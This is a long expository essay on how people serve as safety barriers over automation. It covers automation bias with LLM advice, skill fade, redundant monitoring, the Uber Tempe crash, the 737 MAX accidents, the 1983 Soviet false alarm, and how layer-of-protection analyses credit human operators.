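Warnings about a model's reliability can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light that rated each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The rating was an average from three different language models, so an error that all three missed could still get a green light.

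Results from ordinary use are milder. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, researchers could not tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation, and they found no significant change in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) found that AI could replace the second of two human readers without an unacceptable loss of accuracy once the readers had settled disagreements. These results are reassuring about typical cases, but they provide little evidence of how people respond when the AI makes a rare and serious mistake.

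### Skills that people stop using

A person who notices the hazard still has to deal with it. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process moved smoothly, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. This loss of skill matters more because people take over when something is already wrong and the task is harder than usual.

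Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She also suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which their successors would never acquire.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The Decoder reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the examinations done before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those done afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

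The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed along with the technology. Its results also do not show whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each suspicious growth may search less actively without forgetting how. The difference affects the remedy, because practice restores skill but may not make someone look harder on an ordinary day. Either way, the result matters for a backup, because the doctors did worse without the AI.

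### The time a handover takes

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing. People who control a process by hand keep an up-to-date mental picture of it, including predictions and plans as well as readings. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has to take over from automation in an emergency has no chance to do this, and must either act on minimal information or spend time finding out more.

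The calculation of whether a barrier is live should include the time the operator needs to work out what is happening. In the earlier fuel tank example, the operator needed 17 of the 20 minutes available. If the operator first needs five minutes to work out which pipeline is filling which tank, the total rises to 22 minutes and the tank overflows.

Automation can also hide a fault until the time available to respond has run out. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault holds the readings steady, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the controller reaches its limit. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual corrections and fail in an obvious way.

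Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) sorts emergencies by how quickly someone or something must respond. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. At intermediate speeds, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them.

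Her figure of 15 to 30 minutes comes from a working habit at the start of a normal shift, not from a measured minimum for emergencies. The figure will vary with the plant's complexity and how well its displays summarise recent events.

### Whether a second person helps

An organisation that doubts one person's monitoring can add a second person. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this arrangement in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 participants, nearly all of them students, in a simulated control room. Each participant ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and checked an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some did everything alone, while others shared the checking with a partner at the next workstation, whom they could not see or talk to. Those with partners knew that only the team's result would count. The automation made 144 decisions over about 48 minutes, all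 of them correct.

People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while those with a partner checked 85 each. Between them, the two partners checked 125 different decisions, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing, and it is the same behaviour as the shirking in Scott Sagan's argument about guards.

On average, people working alone left 32 decisions unchecked and pairs left 19. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was small, so the second person may still have helped. If both partners had worked as hard as the people who were alone, and had chosen independently which decisions to check, they would have left only about 7 unchecked. On these figures, loafing removed about half of the possible gain.

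People working alone also checked slightly more over time, while those with partners checked slightly less. The solo group did not show the usual decline in attention, perhaps because the participants were busy throughout and still learning the task.

A follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included real failures of the automation. Participants with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and each pair's combined result was no better than that of one person working alone. Participants who were told to expect feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs then did better than individuals. The loss thus depended on how the work was set up, which an employer can change.

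Professionals also don't check each other's work fully independently. Berman and Dismukes (2010, *Designing a Better Error Trap*) observed airline crews and found that checklists and monitoring by the second pilot caught fewer errors than people generally assume.

Individual feedback can make a second person try harder, but that person still cannot see a hidden hazard. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), an AI read mammograms first and a human reader second. The human readers missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Adding a different kind of checker may help more. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists detected 105 of 115 cancers and an AI detected the other ten. If the AI had replaced one of the radiologists, the programme would have missed four or five of the 115. The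 115 exclude any cancers that all three readers missed.

### Where people do well

Some people have rescued systems after every designed protection had failed, as the crews of the DC-10 without hydraulics and the 747 in the ash cloud did. No automatic system of the time could have improvised a way to steer the DC-10. These cases prove that a person can be a working barrier against a hazard nobody planned for, but each was too unusual to be used to estimate a success rate.

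Both crews had some time and could see how the aircraft responded to their actions. Bainbridge likewise concluded that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers" but become less effective under pressure. She also noted that people who control a process by hand often correct their own mistakes within seconds because they see the effect at once, but may get no such feedback when they set up or monitor automatic equipment.

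With a clear alarm, operators don't have to watch for hours. Bainbridge thought an audible alarm had to do the basic monitoring for unlikely faults, although somebody then has to notice if the alarm itself fails. Too many flashing lights confuse people, so the alarm also has to direct the operator to the right part of the plant.

The order in which people see evidence also matters. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared computer prompts shown with a mammogram to prompts shown only after the person had searched it. People missed fewer cancers when they searched first, without giving more false alarms. Few people chose to see the prompts when they were optional. The readers in the British trial had instructions to examine the films before looking at the prompts, so instructions alone may not be enough.

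Practice works best for emergencies that someone can describe in advance. To learn fast, accurate responses, operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, covering every category of failure in which they will need those responses. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so for these Bainbridge recommended practice in general strategies for solving problems with incomplete information. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they learn the least from daily work.

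Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to the specialists who try to solve such problems. They argue that the specialists' usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can also make a problem worse. For example, a longer procedure may help with the emergencies it describes but leave operators with less practice at thinking for themselves.

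The conditions that make people effective are easiest to provide for hazards that engineers already understand. The operator at the fuel tank would be a much better barrier against leaks if an alarm sounded when the volume pumped didn't match the rise in level, and if the operator rehearsed the response every few months. A hazard that nobody has thought of has no dedicated alarm or rehearsed response, so the operator has to rely on a general understanding of the plant and whatever time is available.

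## Three events in which a person was the only working layer

In a few well-documented cases, the automated layers did not stop a hazard and the outcome depended on people. In 2018 an automated test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking at a phone. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after false sensor readings caused an automatic function to push their noses down. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly dismissed a computer warning of an American missile attack.

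### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

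A diagram of the safeguards against hitting a pedestrian could have shown five layers: the ordinary steering and braking of Uber's system, its emergency braking, Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance, the operator, and a second employee in the passenger seat. In the last few seconds, only the operator could still have prevented the collision, and she was not watching the road.

Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. To avoid her, it had to predict where she was going, and it based its predictions on an object's type and earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane with the traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian,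 and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
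| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead; recognises an emergency but holds back braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

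Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software applied its maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

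Removing the delay alone would have made only a modest difference. If the car had braked within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 31 to 35 mph, because the braking could not build up fast enough. The car lost more time in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the software had detected her but did not predict that she would cross. In Uber's later simulation of the crash, newer software predicted her path and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to avoid hitting her.

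Volvo's own system could also detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake automatically, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain also staged the situation with a dummy on a closed course, where the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. By December 2018, Uber and Volvo had solved both problems, and the two systems could run together.

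Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the person in the driver's seat a tablet to record events and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had been only a partial layer, because the laptop also took attention from the road and the experiments on shared monitoring found that two people do not watch twice as well as one. But a colleague in the next seat would have made it harder for the operator to stream a television show on her phone, as she did throughout the trip.

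The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculates that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. That deadline is cautious, because at 44 mph the car needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds. Either way, the operator had to notice the pedestrian unaided, because the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and did not sound an alert until a second later.

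NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the car's video suggests. In the video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes it seem that even an attentive driver would have had little chance. A police officer driving the same car at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothing, standing in for the pedestrian, when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact.

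The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The operator had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. A camera filmed the operators, so Uber could have discovered such behaviour, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

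In *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, Appicharla (2025) objects that the NTSB did not investigate why the classification kept changing, or whether gaps in the training data were responsible. The answer would help show which other hazards the system was likely to miss. But Uber already knew that people crossed away from crosswalks and had not prepared its software for them. Its training taught operators to watch for this hazard and used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians. After the crash, operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way on test drives.

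### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

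Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either was enough to activate MCAS, as the NTSB explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

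Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees too high. The *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the flight second by second.

| Layer on the diagram | State on Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|
| Installation test of the left sensor, a replacement fitted the day before | Had not revealed the error |
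| Right angle-of-attack sensor | Working, but MCAS did not use it to check the left one |
| "AOA DISAGREE" alert, for a difference between the sensors | Not available on this aircraft |
| Trim switches | Working, but MCAS restarted after each use |
| Cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor | Working, but the pilots had to realise that they needed them |
| Captain and first officer | Able to act, but did not identify the cause |

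The last three rows describe a single barrier, because neither set of switches could help unless a pilot used it. The two pilots could provide some redundancy for each other, but the same confusing alerts affected both.

The recording ended a little over nine minutes after the first MCAS movement. The flaps were at least partly extended for nearly three of those minutes. The captain's control column shook almost continuously to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Air traffic controllers, who knew only that the aircraft had a flight control problem, kept giving new headings. The first officer could not at first find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and each time the captain used the trim switches to bring the nose back up.

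About a minute before the end of the flight, the first officer took control at the captain's request. In that minute, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it nose-up for only about 10. The force on the first officer's control column reached 93 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for brief, two-handed use in the required tests.

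Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous day. They used the cut-out switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely. ThePrint reports that they took 3 minutes 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more, so this crew took 55 times as long. The comparison is a little unfair, since bringing the nose back up is easier than finding out why it keeps dropping, but even that took the crew of flight 610 up to eight seconds.

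The missing AOA DISAGREE alert also weakened the maintenance check between the two flights. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but said in May 2019 that its software had linked it to an optional display, so it did not work on aircraft without that display. KNKT found that the earlier crew could not report the alert because it never appeared. They also did not report the shaking column or their use of the cut-out switches. Mechanics could have fixed the fault only by following the procedure for disagreeing sensors, and nothing in the crew's report indicated that they should use it.

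In flight, the alert would have been at most a partial barrier, because it would have shown the pilots that the sensors disagreed but not that MCAS was moving the stabiliser. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training covered MCAS.

After the Lion Air accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a revised procedure that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the switches at cut-out for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor had read 59 degrees higher than the right. The pilots knew about the cut-out switches, discussed them and apparently used them, but MCAS had already left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on their columns. About half a minute before impact, they appear to have reconnected the motor and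 briefly trimmed upwards. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB states that the airspeed and altitude alerts occurred on this flight too, but SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports only that the conditions for them existed. The flight data do not record the alerts, it says, and the voice recording gives no sign that either pilot noticed them. The captain's display was certainly misleading. It showed a false drop in airspeed, and its steering guidance bar moved to 10 degrees below the horizon.

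### How the pilots' expected response set the hazard rating

In aircraft certification, the manufacturer rates each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A more severe rating requires stronger protection. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement during normal flight as "major", meaning it could reduce control or increase the crew's workload but would not by itself destroy the aircraft.

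The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that the pilots would notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, and then correct the aircraft with the column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would correct such forces immediately.

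Boeing tested part of this in a simulator. According to KNKT, Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser to its limit and beyond before the pilots responded, and they could recover with the column alone. Boeing repeated the assessment in 2016 after extending MCAS to lower speeds, and kept the rating. These tests are reasonable evidence that a pilot facing only a moving stabiliser can control the aircraft.

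But the simulator tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser and not the sensor failure behind it, so the pilots had no shaking column and no airspeed or altitude alerts. On the accident flights, one bad sensor both activated MCAS and produced distractions that made the effect of MCAS harder to recognise. The tests had therefore measured how pilots performed on an easier version of the hazard. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts.

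The favourable rating then reduced the scrutiny of the equipment. AirInsight (2019) reports KNKT's conclusion that a "major" rating did not require the more rigorous failure analysis that a higher rating would have. Such an analysis would have had to cover the effects of a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing's confidence in its assumptions about pilots thus helped justify a design in which the pilots were the only barrier against that fault. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the aircraft's return to service, lists reliance on a single sensor as its first safety issue and repeated resetting of MCAS as its second.

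Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, not just the MAX. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes KNKT as saying they were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be incorrect. A joint study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that methods for validating assumptions about human responses needed improvement.

The safe landing the day before the Lion Air crash shows that pilots could stop MCAS, but three flights are too few to measure how reliably. With one success in three, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1% to 91%.

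### The Soviet false warning of 1983

In 1983 the Soviet Union had only recently begun using satellites to detect the heat of missile launches. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the system's command centre south of Moscow when its computers reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile, followed by four more. No missiles had been launched. The hazard was that Soviet leaders might respond to a false warning with a nuclear attack.

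Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that a detected launch had to pass 28 or 29 automatic checks. The alarm had passed them all, and the computers gave it the highest reliability rating. The checks examined data from the satellites, so they were vulnerable to the same errors, even though they would look like many layers on a diagram. Later explanations attribute the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which a satellite's sensors registered as the heat of rocket engines. If the reflection resembled a launch closely enough, more checks of the same data could not correct the error.

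Petrov had information that the computers did not use. His training had led him to expect an American first strike with a great many missiles, so an attack with five made little military sense. As an engineer who had worked on the system's operating instructions, he knew that it was new and did not fully trust it. Staff at the centre who looked for visible signs of a launch had found none. His instructions gave the computers priority over their reports, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

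This background knowledge could matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on any given night the chance of a real attack was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would then be 100 times as likely to be false as real. If only one attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms typically showed only a few, the odds in favor of a false alarm would rise to about 5,000 to 1. Petrov was far less certain, and later described his decision as roughly a 50-50 guess.

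Ground-based radar could provide an independent check because it detected the missiles themselves instead of the heat of their engines. But it could not see beyond the horizon, so it would detect missiles only some minutes after the satellites had reported their launch. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had made his decision about five minutes after the first alarm. The lack of a radar report was weak evidence then, since missiles just launched from the United States would still have been below the radars' horizon. It became much stronger evidence as the minutes passed and the radars still detected nothing. Petrov told the BBC that he was sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

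These details come mainly from interviews Petrov gave years later, so they are less certain than flight recorder data. Accounts also differ on how much depended on him. According to the Washington Post, the alert had already reached the general staff automatically because several launches had appeared in quick succession. His report could still influence how his superiors interpreted the alert, but he could not have kept it from them. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a decision to use nuclear weapons would have required confirmation from several systems, including ground radar.

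If that statement is right, Petrov was the only working layer at the warning centre during the first minutes, but not the last barrier before a nuclear war. But the Russian government had an interest in making its command system look safe, and a rule requiring confirmation does not show how leaders would have behaved in a crisis. Relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were unusually tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The later layers went untested that night because Petrov's judgement was correct and the radars detected no missiles.

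His success does not establish how often an officer in his position would succeed, since someone who made the right decision only one time in 20 could also have made it that night. The event also tested only one kind of mistake, acting on a false alarm. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have done just as well that night, but would also have dismissed the warning of a real attack.

### How each person became the only layer

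At Tempe, Uber's design decisions left the operator as the only working layer. Uber held back the emergency braking to avoid false alarms, let Volvo's system switch off to avoid interference, and removed the second employee after simplifying the recording task. Each decision had a practical reason, but Uber did not replace the lost layers with equivalent ones. An engineer could have worked out from the design, before the crash, that only the operator remained.

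On the 737 MAX, one sensor could activate MCAS, and the remaining barrier was the pilots, who had switches to stop it. Boeing assumed they would use the switches in time, but had not tested this with the alerts that a failed sensor would produce. Someone looking only at the design would not have seen how weak this barrier was.

In the 1983 false alarm, the weakness was the satellites' view of the Earth. The automatic checks could all work as intended and still approve a false alarm, because they were checking a misleading signal. Repairing an individual check would not have made it independent of the satellites. At Buncefield, by contrast, the independent switch was disabled.

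The people had very different amounts of time and information. The Tempe operator had a clear view of the pedestrian but only 2 to 4 seconds. The Lion Air pilots had about nine minutes, but the faulty sensor also corrupted some of the information they needed to understand the problem. Petrov had perhaps 15 minutes before radar could contribute, and his reasons for doubt did not come from the satellites.

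Delay also helped Petrov, whose task was to prevent a response, because every minute without a radar detection made it clearer that the alarm was false. It hurt the Tempe operator, because each second brought the car about 20 metres closer to the pedestrian. The Lion Air pilots could hold the aircraft for several minutes by trimming against MCAS, but once they stopped trimming enough, they had less than a minute left.

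## How reliability analysis counts a person as a layer

Boeing assumed that pilots would stop a runaway stabiliser in time, and this assumption helped set the hazard's rating. Analysts at chemical plants and fuel depots make similar assumptions about operators but express them as numbers. They give the operator a probability of failure on demand (PFD) and multiply it by the PFDs of the machines, usually in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

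### The steps of a LOPA

The analyst starts with one initiating event and one consequence. Suppose that mistakes in planning deliveries would overfill a tank 0.1 times a year if nothing intervened. The analyst lists the safeguards, a loose term for anything that lowers the risk, such as the gauge, the alarms, the operators' training and the fire plan. The analyst may then multiply that frequency by the failure probabilities of only those safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers (IPLs).

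British guidance written after the Buncefield explosion sets three tests for an independent protection layer (IPL). *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), a talk by an engineer at HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory, describes them. The layer must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. It must be effective, which means it can prevent the accident without help from another layer. An effective layer has to "detect – think – do", so an alarm alone does not count. The layer must also be auditable, so that the site can prove these claims with records.

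The analyst then multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the PFD of each IPL. Many analysts also multiply by conditional modifiers, such as the probability that the fuel ignites or that someone is nearby. The analyst then compares the result with a target. Suppose the result is 0.01 spills a year for a tank with a single IPL, whose PFD is 0.1. If the site accepts one spill in 1,000 years, the result is ten times the target, and the site needs another layer with a PFD of 0.1 or lower.

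An operator who answers an alarm usually gets a PFD of 0.1. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, a consultants' account of current industry practice, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) treat this as the most credit a LOPA should give. McLeod notes that some companies give operators no credit at all. He also reads the IEC 61511 standard as requiring every layer to reduce risk at least a hundredfold, which would rule out an operator with a PFD of 0.1, but most analysts accept a tenfold reduction.

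The operator must also detect, decide and act in time, and Bridges and colleagues set rules for calculating how long this takes. They count detection as at least four hours if the operator would find the problem only on a round made every four hours. They allow five minutes for a decision in a simple plant and ten in a complex one, provided the alarm is clear and the operator has a troubleshooting guide. The total should usually be no more than half the time the process takes to reach the accident. The tank operator in the earlier example needed 17 of the 20 minutes available, so would get no credit under this rule.

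They also exclude any response that requires the operator to diagnose a new kind of fault, and label such responses "Beyond LOPA". An analyst who follows this rule cannot count the operator as a layer of protection against a hazard that nobody foresaw, even if the operator is the only barrier left.

### Counting one person twice

Suppose that the tank has two layers. An operator watches the gauge, and an operator answers a separate high-level alarm. The analyst gives each a PFD of 0.1 and calculates

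0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 spills a year

This meets the target of one spill in 1,000 years. But suppose both layers depend on the same person to start a manual shutdown. If that person is ill, busy elsewhere or convinced the tank still has room, both layers fail. If that person's failures account for nearly all of each layer's PFD, the alarm adds almost no protection, and the tank spills about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years.

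The second layer is worth more if equipment failures also matter. Many British analysts gave each such layer a PFD of 0.19, by combining a 10% chance that the equipment fails with a 10% chance that the operator does (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Two independent layers of this kind would both fail on 3.6% of demands. If they have separate equipment but share an operator, the figure is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109

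or about 11%. The second alarm still helps when the first one's equipment fails, but it reduces failures by a factor of only 1.7, while multiplication suggests a factor of five. The double count matters because a site that appears to meet its target has no reason to install an automatic cut-off.

Both HSE and the consultants have rules against this. According to Chambers, HSE would refuse credit for an operator who uses another layer's valve, relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, or has other demands on their time. Most control room operators would have other demands. Bridges and colleagues give no credit to an operator whose own error started the event, because the fatigue, illness or misunderstanding behind the error may still be present when the alarm sounds.

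### The British fuel-tank studies

After the Buncefield explosion, operators of British fuel depots sent the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) their layers of protection analysis (LOPA) studies of tank overfills. HSE passed 15 of the studies to its laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. In 11 of the 15, both layers against overfilling were an alarm and an operator's response to it. Different people could have answered the two alarms, but many of the studies did not show that the layers were independent.

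Five of the seven studies that the reviewers examined in detail gave operators several roles.

| Company | The operator's roles in the calculation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A (kerosene and ethanol from ships) | Monitors the delivery, which lowers the initiating frequency; watches the gauge as a layer | The analysts may have counted the same monitoring twice |
| C (fuels from rail cars) | Sets up and monitors the delivery; answers the alarms as a layer | The same staff do all of this |
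| D (petrol from ships and a pipeline) | Notices a failed gauge; answers the high alarm; answers the high-high alarm | All three need the same operator |
| E (petrol blending) | Answers the gauge's alarm; answers the independent alarm | Apparently the same operator answers both |
| G (a petrol-like liquid from a processing plant) | Fails to monitor the tank, as an initiating event; answers the alarm; starts the manual shutdown | The layers share too many components |

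Company E's study closely resembles the double count above. Its analysts used PFDs of 0.1 and 0.085, which multiply to 0.0085. Chambers and colleagues concluded that only one of the two layers should be counted. That change alone would raise the combined PFD at least tenfold.

Company C's analysts gave staff no credit for monitoring deliveries that those staff had set up, but gave the same staff credit for answering alarms, reasoning that an alarm offers a second chance to catch a mistake. This is partly reasonable, since an alarm can correct a lapse of attention, but it is less likely to correct a false belief, such as one about which tank is filling.

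Some of the least believable numbers were for the initiating events. Company D's analysts considered a ship that carried more petrol than its documents showed. They multiplied the chance that the documents were wrong by the chances that a third party's check, the operator monitoring the delivery, and another operator watching the gauge would each miss the excess. With four ship deliveries a year and nine tanks, they calculated that this would overfill a given tank about once in 300 million years. Both operators and one of the protection layers relied on the same gauging system, and at Buncefield such a gauge had stuck about once a week.

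Across the 15 studies, the total frequency of initiating events ranged from about 12 a year to about once in 4,000 years, a factor of 50,000. The sites differed, but the one with the highest frequency had only about 14 times as many deliveries as the one with the lowest. The analysts for the highest-frequency site had used a formal method to estimate human errors, and the reviewers thought these analysts might have been too pessimistic.

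Human error dominated some of the figures in every study, yet only one study included a sensitivity analysis to test how much the result changes when an assumption changes, and it varied only one assumption. Company G's analysts also multiplied the calculated risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Neither is a valid factor in a LOPA, but together they cut the calculated risk tenfold, as much as a complete extra layer would.

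The reviewers worked only from the documents and could not check the sites, so some apparent double counts may have had an explanation. Most of the errors did not stop the analysts from asking for more protection, since 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or better system, typically one that would close the inlet valve automatically. Double counting was more dangerous in the three studies that found the existing layers sufficient, including those of companies A and C.

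HSE and the industry published new guidance in December 2009, and the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind had to submit studies that followed it. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A discussion of some common pitfalls in the application of LOPA*, describe one study the regulators reviewed, in which an operator read the gauge and a colleague confirmed the level by dipping the tank. The analysts gave each person an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one failure in a million. This calculation is valid only if the errors are independent, but two people who work together at the same site can influence each other.

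HSE's human factors experts considered even a single error probability of 0.001 very low for an operator. One engineer said his company had always used its values, but he did not know where they came from. None of the studies listed a human factors specialist among the participants. Chambers and Pearson saw better supporting evidence in some of the new studies.

### Where a human error probability comes from

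Human reliability analysis is meant to replace such borrowed numbers with an estimate for the actual task, called a human error probability (HEP). The HEP takes the place of a PFD when the layer is a person. Analysts divide the task into steps, such as noticing the alarm, identifying the tank and closing the right valve. They then choose a baseline error probability for each step and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure, fatigue and poor labels.

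The adjustment is easy to leave out. Some of the British analysts used a method called HEART, which has a table of baseline HEPs for different types of task and a list of conditions that raise them. Chambers and Pearson found that analysts often used the baseline without applying any of the conditions, so their HEPs were too low. Where analysts used the method correctly, the results looked reasonable.

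Bridges and colleagues adapted their version from a method for American nuclear plants. It starts with an error rate of 0.0008, which they regard as the lowest possible. The analyst multiplies this by a factor for practice, which is about 1 for someone who performs the response 250 times a year, 27 for someone who performs it once a year and 109 for someone who performs it once in ten years. Further factors account for the working conditions.

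| Practice | Conditions | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Ideal | 0.02 |
| Once a year | Slight fatigue (× 2) | 0.04 |
| Once a year | Slight fatigue (× 2), procedures at most 75% accurate (× 20) | 0.88 |
| Once in ten years | Ideal | 0.09 |
| Once in ten years | Slight fatigue (× 2) | 0.17 |

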